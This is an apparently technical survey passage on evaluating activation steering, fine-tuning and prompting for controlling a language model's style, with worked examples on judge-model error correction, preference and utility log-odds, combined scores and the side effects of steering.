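| Instrument | Example for formality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text counts | Contractions and exclamation marks per 100 words | Easy to confuse with length or difficulty |
| Style classifier | A small model trained on labelled formal and informal text | Learns any difference between the two sets |
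| Judge model | A score against a written standard | May reward garbled or unusual text |
| Human raters | Blind ratings by several people | Slow and expensive |
| Response probabilities | Probability of a formal reply against a breezy one | Covers only the replies supplied |

Counting features of a text takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the language of a text by its share of Greek letters, after removing code and formulas. They rejected sentence count as a measure of reasoning steps because it was just the word count divided by about 12. A shop that counted polite phrases without dividing by length could also end up measuring length, since longer replies have room for more of them.

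Style measures can also change together. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that when users asked models to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the models also made it more formal. An increase in long words could therefore mean that the shop's replies have become more formal, harder to read, or both.

Style classifiers can learn the same confusions from their training text. If the formal examples are mostly letters and the informal ones mostly chat messages, a classifier may learn to recognise letter-writing rather than formality.

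The shop can measure the shift without judging new text by supplying a formal and a breezy reply and computing the probability the model assigns to each. *Where to Steer* (2026) scores open-ended behaviour by the difference between the summed log-probabilities of two such replies. Every extra token lowers the sum, so the two replies should be about equally long. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instead used probabilities to measure how natural each steered reply was for the unsteered model. They computed the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the reply under the desired system prompt.

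### Checking a judge model

Judge models are convenient because they can read any reply and apply a written standard, but their errors can change the measured excess. Suppose a judge labels a fraction $a$ of formal replies as formal, and also a fraction $b$ of the others by mistake. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge reports

$$r = a\theta + b(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

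With $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.05$, a reported rate of 80% corresponds to a true rate of 88%, and a reported 35% to 35.3%. If the same error rates apply to all four cells of the table, the true excess is $45 / 0.85 \approx 53$ points. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. In this example they cancel only partly, because the judge's errors reduce the measured excess from about 53 points to 45, although they would not create an excess where none existed.

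A bigger problem is when the judge makes different errors on the two models. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, such as by scoring nonsense as hallucination. A judge might likewise label a stiff, garbled reply as formal, and the original model would produce few such replies.

To estimate $a$ and $b$, the shop needs people to label some of the replies the judge labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the reported rate with these estimates and including their uncertainty in the final interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average error on the hand-labelled replies. If the judge labelled 80 of 100 such replies formal and people labelled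 85 formal, the shop would add 5 percentage points to the judge's rate.

The hand-labelled set should include replies from both models to both classes of prompt, and the raters should not know which model wrote each one. The set also has to be large enough to estimate $a$ precisely. If the judge correctly labels 18 of 20 formal replies, the estimate is 0.90, with an uncertainty of about ±0.13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that small labelled sets can make corrected rates unstable and that no correction fully makes up for a poor judge.

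Judge models can agree well with people. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the median score of three judge models with human scores on 180 responses, which covered every model, behaviour and steering strength in the test. The correlation was 0.927. Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but it had trouble when a reply was based on a misunderstanding of the question, and still put it into one of the categories. The shop can reduce this problem by giving its judge a third option for replies that are neither formal nor breezy.

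Kaplan had the judge score 600 replies twice, and it gave the same label both times for 98.5% of them. Most of the noise in his comparisons came from randomness in the tested models, so more prompts would have improved precision more than a better judge would. However, a consistent judge can still be biased, and adding prompts would not correct that.

### Preference and utility log-odds

A rise in the probability of a formal reply can mean two things: the model may favour formality more, or it may have become better at answering the prompt in either style. Xu and colleagues try to separate the two with a matched pair of responses. For a prompt $x$, let $A^+$ be the formal response and $A^-$ the breezy one, with losses

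$$\mathcal{L}_+ = -\log P(A^+ \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_- = -\log P(A^- \mid x).$$

They assume that each probability is the product of two factors. One is the probability $P(u \mid x)$ of completing the task, which is the same for both responses. The other is the probability of choosing that style, and the two style probabilities sum to 1. Dividing one response's probability by the other's cancels the task factor and leaves the preference log-odds:

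$$\text{Pref}(x) = \log \frac{P(A^+ \mid x)}{P(A^- \mid x)} = \mathcal{L}_- - \mathcal{L}_+$$

Adding the two probabilities instead cancels the style factor and gives $P(u \mid x)$. Its log-odds are the utility log-odds:

$$\text{Util}(x) = \log \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_+} + e^{-\mathcal{L}_-}}{1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}_+} - e^{-\mathcal{L}_-}}$$

The next table works through an example with very short replies, since long ones have tiny probabilities.

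| State of the model | Formal reply | Breezy reply | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Moderate steering | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Strong steering | 0.018 | 0.002 | 2.20 | −3.89 |

Moderate steering reverses the preference and leaves utility unchanged. Strong steering further increases the preference for the formal reply, but makes that reply less probable than in the original model because most of the probability shifts to other text.

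The formula counts only two responses as successes, so utility falls even if the model switches to a different formal reply that is just as good. When utility falls, it is worth reading the replies to see whether they have become worse.

Xu and colleagues suggest using the average loss per token when the responses differ in length, but this can make utility undefined. For example, if the average losses are 0.5 and 0.9, then $e^{-0.5} + e^{-0.9} \approx 1.01$, and the utility formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. Preference remains defined because it is just the difference between the losses.

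### How preference and utility change with strength

Xu and colleagues multiplied each change by a factor $m$ and tracked both measures as $m$ varied. They tested ordinary weight updates, LoRA updates and steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using tasks about psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench.

The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of change. Preference rose roughly in a straight line while $m$ was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$, fell as the change grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. In some cases a slight change raised utility a little.

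The proposed explanation is that activations from ordinary text lie in or near a limited region, which Xu and colleagues call a manifold, and that later layers can process activations reliably only near it. A small push changes the preference without leaving the region. A large one takes the activation outside it, where the later layers respond less predictably. They represent this with a factor $D(m)$, which is close to 1 near the region and shrinks with distance:

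$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-k}$$

$$\text{Pref}(m) = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{Util}(m) = \gamma\,D(m) + c$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, and $L$ and $k$ control how quickly $D$ shrinks. The slope $\alpha$ measures how well the push aligns with the preference, and $\beta$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants. The next table uses $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $k = 1$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$, $b = 0$, $\gamma = 3$ and $c = -2$.

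| Strength $m$ | $D(m)$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

In this example, raising the strength from 2 to 4 costs 0.9 in utility and does not increase the preference at all.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases, but this only weakly supports the explanation. The fits use separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $k$ for positive and negative strengths, so the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth curves. A more direct test would measure how far the activations move from their usual region and check whether utility falls with that distance. Whether or not the explanation is right, increasing the strength beyond some point lost more utility and gained less preference for every kind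 of change tested.

### Combined scores

Many studies combine several scores from a judge model into one. AxBench gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$), and takes their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of $3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If any score is zero, the result is set to zero, so a perfectly formal reply that ignores the complaint scores zero. An ordinary average would give that reply 1.33.

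The combined score doesn't show which part failed. A reply that gets half marks for formality, relevance or fluency and full marks for the other two scores 1.5 whichever one fell short. Averaging over replies loses more detail, because an average of 1 can mean that every reply scored 1 on everything, or that half the replies were perfect and the other half useless.

The shop also has to take the harmonic mean of each reply's scores before averaging across replies. Suppose half the replies are formal but irrelevant (2, 0, 2) and half are relevant but informal (0, 2, 2). Each reply's harmonic mean is zero, so the average is also zero. Averaging each of the three scores across replies first would instead give 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

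The ranking of methods can depend on which score is used. Xu and colleagues changed Gemma's weights with two different training objectives. One scored higher on the concept alone (1.85 against 1.78), while the other scored slightly higher on the harmonic mean (1.64 against 1.62).

The harmonic mean cannot measure targeting. A model can score 2 on every complaint even if it answers every other message formally too, and a good breezy reply to a recipe request scores zero because it isn't formal. For messages that aren't complaints, the shop should report relevance and fluency separately from the rate of formal replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also scores relevance and fluency separately, each from 0 to 2, and uses the same test examples for every steering method and strength.

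### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Increasing the steering strength can make a model's text more formal, until the text becomes incoherent. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering vectors could express a personality trait more strongly than prompting did, but clearly reduced text quality. Comparing each method at its highest trait score would therefore favour whichever one the researchers applied most strongly.

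Suppose the shop tests two methods at three strengths and has a judge score coherence from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Method A: formal replies | Method A: coherence | Method B: formal replies | Method B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% | 94 | 55% | 93 |
| Medium | 65% | 90 | 72% | 90 |
| High | 90% | 78 | 80% | 76 |

Method A reaches the highest rate of formal replies, but method B has the higher rate when both methods have a coherence of 90. A comparison at one strength would not show this reversal. The shop should either set a minimum acceptable coherence and compare the methods there, or plot formality against coherence for the whole range of strengths.

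Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the strongest trait among those that kept at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise compared steering methods at matched coherence. Raj instead limited the loss of ability, choosing the strength with the largest gain among those that seemed unlikely to lower scores on three multiple-choice tests by more than a set amount. Both the gain and the limit held up on new questions for only 9 of 24 settings when the limit was 1 percentage point, and for 40 of 55 when it was 3 points. The stricter limit may have failed so often partly because the test sets were too small to confirm such a small loss. Either way, a setting chosen to meet a limit needs checking on new data.

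Replies can be equally coherent but differ in quality. Herbster and colleagues defined coherence as fluency, structure and grammar, so a coherent reply can still be wrong or irrelevant. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, their three methods all scored about 87 to 89 for coherence, but the one that steered every token by the same amount harmed the model's abilities the most and caused more repetition in long conversations.

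### Averages that conceal the change

A single rate over all messages can hide whether a change is targeted. If complaints make up 5% of the shop's messages, raising formality from 20% to 80% on complaints alone raises the overall rate from 20% to 23%. Raising formality by 3 points on every kind of message has the same effect on the overall rate. Similarly, the overall score in Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour didn't move, although two of the seven had shifted clearly.

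An average can also improve for the wrong reason. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering reduced stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which could not be seen in the aggregate measures.

For example, suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are stereotyped, 40 go against the stereotype and 10 are unrelated to the question. A researcher who leaves out the unrelated answers would report that 56% are stereotyped. If steering turns the 10 unrelated answers into ones that go against the stereotype, the reported share falls to 50%, even though the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers. The shop should therefore count every kind of reply before and after the change, including those that are neither formal nor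 breezy.

### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage from steering, just as they missed damage in the models that Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned. Raj chose steering strengths that limited the drop in scores on three such tests. With the limit set at 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which the model answered in writing, still fell by an average of 10 percentage points. The average is better evidence than any single result, because Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings. In some open-ended tests, the steered model never stopped writing, which cannot happen when it only has to choose a letter.

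The intended effect can also differ between formats. Raj found that steering towards or away from sycophancy moved written answers in the intended direction, but steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Gao and colleagues found one reason for such mismatches. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which each letter had a fixed meaning (C, for example, always meant "expected"), then reassigned the letters in the test. Steering mostly favoured the original letter rather than the original meaning. The result varied by task and model, and on a different set of moral judgements steering favoured the meaning. They also tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on written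 ones, whereas the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in written answers.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) likewise reports side effects in longer outputs, such as promotional content, that hardly showed up in single-token scores. The shop's customers read whole replies, so those should be the main evidence.

The shift can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, then tested whether the model would turn down resources it did not need. With reasoning on, it turned them down about as often as the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights turned them down 30 percentage points less often. If the shop's assistant will sometimes skip reasoning to save time or money, the shop needs to measure all four rates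 in both modes.

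## Which styles steering can produce

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on the style. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each behaviour's steering vector as a difference in means at layer 15, and a judge model scored how strongly the responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. They also scored the same model's responses when they prompted it to adopt each behaviour.

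| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Format cues gave mixed results. Double spacing worked, but steering towards capital letters often left the model below the baseline.

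Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply facts, such as what Curie discovered. But the model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it already had the facts it needed, and the vector failed to bring them out.

The order of the other types is less certain. When the same paper tests different steering strengths, stock personas peak higher than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. Public figures come last in both. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but reports no results for it.

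### Tones and formats

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) looked more closely at style in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, testing 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each preference, they searched for the layer and steering strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping average coherence to at least 75 out of 100.

Six styles were among the ten that steering produced most effectively on both models: formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten it produced least effectively on both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, third-person narration and conditional expressions. Steering towards emojis worked well only on Qwen, and towards onomatopoeia only on Llama.

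The kitchenware shop's request is therefore one of the easier ones. The two studies had different results for capitals, but their tasks also differed. Subbiah and colleagues wanted a few words capitalised for emphasis. They also tuned the layer and strength for each style, whereas Bas and Novak used layer 15 throughout.

### Transfer to other tasks

Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their vectors on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They then applied the same vectors as the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many styles became much weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Header structure and second-person narration transferred poorly on both models, while tweet style became stronger on both.

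Part of this change may come from the scoring, because the team used a different judge model and scale for the summaries and emails. The tasks also differ from the original questions in ways that should matter. For example, a summary has to follow a source text, which leaves less room for a style to show. If the shop tunes a formality vector on general questions, it should tune its strength again on real customer messages.

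### Rise and fall with strength

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few format-like behaviours kept improving as strength increased. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average probably includes many strengths well past the peak, so it is a poor guide to coherence at a well-chosen strength.

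Too much steering can destroy the style it is meant to produce. Suppose a reply so far reads "We apologise for the damage to your", and the model gives "order" a probability of 0.90, "kettle" 0.09 and "esteemed" 0.01. A vector meant to make the reply more formal adds 1 to the logit of "esteemed" for each unit of steering strength and nothing to the others. At a strength of 2, the probability of "esteemed" is about 0.07, and at 6 it is about 0.80. The vector adds the same amount at the next token, so the model may well write "esteemed" again, and the repetition would stop the reply from sounding formal.

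In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 190 readers to see what people notice. They steered an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions by adding a vector at every layer, at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each vector was the average activation on Reddit comments with one emotion minus the average for the other categories. Readers rated each text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the target emotion.

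| Target emotion | Unsteered | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 3.10 |

The scores for joy, sadness and anger had started to fall at the highest steering strength, while those for disgust and fear were still rising. Surprise, the sixth emotion, fell from 1.47 to 1.18. The team had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and only 814 expressing fear, so a shortage of examples does not explain why steering failed to produce surprise.

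Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15 because comprehensibility declined beyond it. For disgust, comprehensibility was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15 and 2.77 at 0.35. But the disgust was fairly faint at 0.15, where readers rated it only 1.98 out of 7.

Steering also changed what the texts described. When prompted for a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the model wrote about spaghetti and television without steering, and about a mother who could not afford a washing machine when steered towards anger. A shop that steers its model towards a sterner tone should therefore check that the model still states the refund terms correctly.

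### Readers, classifiers and other instruments

Individual readers agreed only modestly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the five emotions that steering could produce scored between 0.24 and 0.43 for single ratings and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten readers' ratings. For surprise, even the averages reached only 0.28, partly because the texts hardly differed in how surprised they sounded.

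An automatic emotion classifier's scores correlated with the readers' average ratings at 0.97 or higher for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. Each correlation uses only eight averages, one per steering strength, and two measures that both rise with strength will correlate well even if they disagree about individual texts.

Readers also perceived related emotions that the classifier mostly missed. Steering towards disgust at a strength of 0.25 raised readers' anger ratings from 1.00 to 2.97. A formality classifier could similarly miss that the shop's replies have started to sound cold.

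The choice of measure can even determine whether a style's expression appears to fall. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, steered a model towards particular authors' styles and scored the results with several style measures. As the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.9, one measure fell from 0.409 to 0.311 and another rose from 0.247 to 0.375. Over the same range, similarity in meaning to the source text dropped from 0.761 to 0.296, so the second measure gave higher scores to text that had lost most of its content.

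### Predicting which vectors will work

Bas and Novak found no sign in the contrast texts that would tell the shop whether a vector will work. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between how far apart the two sets of texts were and how well the vector steered was −0.045. Their paper is unclear about whether this distance is between activations or between judged trait scores.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 across 38 datasets and six models. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations within each set:

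$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Each trace is the sum of the variances of the activation's numbers within one set of texts. In the two-number example, the shop's formal and breezy replies to the same complaints gave $d = (1, 0)$, and their variances add up to 0.045, so the ratio is about 22. If the replies' activations lay twice as far from the same averages, $d$ would not change but the ratio would fall to about 5.6.

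Spread also matters because it makes vectors from small samples longer. With $n$ independent texts in each set, the expected squared length of the vector is the true squared length plus the total variance divided by $n$. If the true squared length is 1 and the total variance is 40, the expected squared length is 5 with ten texts per set and 1.4 with a hundred. This fits another of Bas and Novak's results, in which larger sets of examples produced smaller activation differences but better steering, and allowed higher steering strengths.

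The two studies also measured success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai tracked how fast the logit gap between two multiple-choice answers grew as steering strength increased. This measure can fail to reflect damage to written replies, but the ratio may still help the shop compare sets of contrast texts.

### The style of one author

Tran and colleagues divided an author's style into seven aspects and built a vector for each. For tone, for example, they had the model rewrite a sample of the author's texts in the opposite tone, then subtracted the average activation on the rewrites from the average on the originals. The first column of scores below shows how similar the steered text was to the author's style, on a scale from −1 to 1, for Reddit authors on Llama-3.2-3B. The second shows how often a judge model found that the rewrites had changed the intended aspect more than any other.

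| Aspect | Similarity to the author | Rewrites that mainly changed this aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.463 | 50.5% |
| Tone | 0.427 | 93.5% |
| Perspective | 0.403 | 63.5% |
| Structure | 0.399 | 25.5% |
| Syntax | 0.333 | 87.0% |
| Vocabulary | 0.310 | 98.5% |
| Surface features, such as capitals and emojis | 0.103 | not reported |

Tone is the clearest success, because its score was high and its rewrites mainly changed tone. Figurative language scored highest and surface habits lowest, but half of the rewrites meant to change figurative language mainly changed something else. The high scores for figurative language and structure may come from rewrites that altered several aspects at once, and so captured more of the author's style.

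A single vector from neutral rewrites scored only 0.055. Merging the vectors for the four best aspects gave 0.485, barely more than figurative language alone, and merging all seven lowered the score to 0.388. The aspect vectors shared a large common component, and once the team removed it, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. These remaining differences do carry style, since the common component scored 0.267 alone, 0.339 with the merged differences added and 0.153 with them subtracted.

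Using separate aspects helped less on Qwen3-4B than on Llama-3.2-3B. On the main Reddit test, scored from 0 to 1, the merged vector scored 0.676 on Llama and a single vector scored 0.552. On Qwen, the scores were 0.678 and 0.655. Prompts that described the author's style scored between 0.478 and 0.533 on Qwen. TinyStyler, a small model trained for this task, scored 0.788, but its outputs were more than four times as long as the source texts. In 210 judgments, human judges preferred the steered Qwen texts 114 times and TinyStyler's 71 times, with 25 ties.

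Style is harder to imitate in scientific abstracts, because they leave an author less freedom. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write abstracts in the style of 203 researchers, given three examples from each. They tested whether a classifier could identify the author, and used a judge model to compare each text with the real abstract.

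| Method | Attributed to the right author | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | 31.0% | 97.9% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Steering vector | 34.5% | 94.3% |
| LoRA, with the examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | – |

The classifier could identify 31.0% of authors from the topic alone, so style could add at most about 22 points. Steering added 3.5 points, and LoRA added 18.8 but produced repetitive text. The gain from steering may not reflect individual authors' styles, since Popp and colleagues did not test whether steering just made the text more like human-written abstracts in general.

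Tran and colleagues also tested formality as a simpler case. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B to make formal text informal, the style score was 0.772, compared with 0.555 for the best prompt that described the style. For making informal text formal, which is what the shop needs, steering scored 0.568 and the best such prompt scored 0.660. The prompted rewrites were many times longer than the originals, which gives the style measure more text to score, so the higher score is not clear evidence that prompting works better. Still, a style that is easy to produce by steering may be just as easy to request in a prompt.

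### Adding several vectors

Suppose the shop wants replies that are formal and also use bullet points. It could add one vector for each:

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2$$

Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two vectors, and the table compares three of them. The drop is the change in average style score compared with steering with each vector alone. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

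| Method | Qwen: drop | Qwen: coherence | Llama: drop | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add at full strength | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers at full strength | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Adding steering vectors at full strength makes the combined steering too strong. The team had already tuned each vector for the strongest expression that kept the text coherent, and two perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41. Removing the overlap between the vectors does not help, because their lengths still combine.

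Averaging has the opposite problem, because it dilutes each style as more are added. The team scaled the vectors to the same length, averaged them and multiplied the result by a fixed $\alpha$, so with $n$ styles each one received a strength of $\alpha/n$. They set $\alpha$ to twice the average length of their vectors, which gave each style about one average length when two were combined and half that when four were. With four vectors, most methods expressed the styles weakly or not at all, yet the output from averaged vectors became more coherent as styles were added. Dilution would produce this pattern, so the weak results for four styles do not by themselves show that the styles conflict.

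Some combinations do conflict. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits on Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs both traits stayed close to the level each reached alone, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both dropped by more than 20 points. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the unsteered model showed neither trait strongly, presumably because a trait the model already shows depends little on its vector.

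Vectors can also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, with an effect 18% as large as the main one. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) adds that one vector changes the activations the next one acts on. Instead, one can build a single vector for the whole combination, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does for personality. The shop could contrast formal, bulleted replies with breezy replies in plain paragraphs, and would then have only one strength to tune.

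### Why some styles resist a single vector

One possible explanation is that steering works only for styles the model already represents. Zeng and colleagues' experiments with 53 traits on two models partly test this. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were already strong without steering and had little room to increase, 28 increased under steering, and one was not strong to begin with and did not increase. Exaggerated styles such as hyperbole increased most. The best candidates therefore seem to be styles that a model can produce but normally doesn't. Formality in a breezy shop assistant fits that description, but so do third-person narration and question-and-answer structure, and steering worked badly for both. Public figures are another exception, since a prompt was enough to make the model imitate them.

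Another explanation is that a constant vector applies the same change at every token, while some styles need different changes at different tokens. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, and a screenplay alternates between names, dialogue and directions. The same difficulty appears in an example from Tran and colleagues, where the author being imitated sometimes wrote whole sentences in capitals. The steered rewrite of a post about the footballer Marco Verratti begins "VerrATTI IS". The vector made capitals more likely, but not in the places where the author would use them.

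But bullet points and rhetorical questions also belong only in certain places, and steering worked well for them. The later layers may determine where they appear once the vector has made them more likely, and one bullet point makes the next more likely. This self-reinforcement would also explain why steering works for formality, since a formal opening usually leads to formal text. It does not explain why steering failed for question-and-answer structure, which should reinforce itself in the same way.

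Popp and colleagues trained one network to predict a steering vector for each author and another to predict LoRA weights, whose effect can vary from token to token. At the same three layers, the LoRA weights led to the right author for 36.5% of abstracts and the vectors for 34.0%, a difference of five out of 203. The gap should have been larger if the vectors' lack of token-by-token variation were the main obstacle to copying an author.

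Conflict between the parts of a style is a more plausible explanation for authors. An author's tone, syntax and perspective may each need a different steering direction, and averaging these into one would partly cancel them out. The same explanation could apply to public figures, who combine a manner of speaking with particular knowledge, but none of these studies tested that. Formality also has several parts, such as fewer contractions, longer words and more distance from the reader, but these usually occur together in ordinary text, so one direction can change them all.

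## Fine-tuning, steering and prompting compared

The kitchenware shop could make its model reply formally to complaints by fine-tuning it, steering it or writing a system prompt. Few studies test all three under the same conditions. Ostermann and colleagues point out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, steering and prompting as ways to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept in their answers. It used 500 concepts and gave each answer a harmonic-mean score from 0 to 2. Prompting had the highest average (0.89), followed by LoReFT (0.74), SFT (0.68) and LoRA (0.62). Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.24. The SFT figure covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model, where prompting averaged 0.71, so the gap between SFT and prompting was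 small. Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and no other method scored above 0.78. The jointly trained vectors of Bao and colleagues later scored about the same as prompting on the smaller model but well below it on the larger one.

### Counting more side effects

AxBench's score covers only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, from October 2026, introduces SteerScope, a suite that covers more of them, and uses it to test 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. These are 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and SFT. The training data had 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. SFT again covered only 20 concepts because it takes so much compute.

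SteerScope has 15 measures. One is how strongly the concept appears in the answers. Eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. SteerScope expresses the loss on each side-effect measure as a share of that measure's scale, then averages the eleven losses.

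Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. PSR, which imitates a prompt, had the best combined scores of the steering methods when applied at every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their scales, respectively.

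PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but prompting did less harm, so the choice depends on how strong an effect someone needs. To check whether the result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally, the team drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method, including LoRA and SFT, both expressed the concepts more strongly and did less harm than prompting. When the weights concentrated on a few side effects, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

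An average over eleven measures can hide a serious failure. A method that cut accuracy in mathematics from 60% to 5% and changed nothing else would lower the average by only 5 percentage points. SteerScope also applies every intervention to every prompt, including mathematics problems. If the shop steers only when a gate detects a complaint, it should avoid most of this harm on other messages, provided the gate works.

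The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on everyday instructions in English, and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2. The combined gain uses AxBench's harmonic mean.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Combined gain, English | Combined gain, other languages | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
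| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% |
| SFT (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% |

With LoRA and SFT, replies expressed the concepts more strongly than with prompting, but lost more relevance to the question. Part of that loss comes from the test, because the concept usually has nothing to do with the question. Making a reply formal should reduce its relevance less. The SFT row is also hard to compare with the others because it covers 13 concepts and they cover 50.

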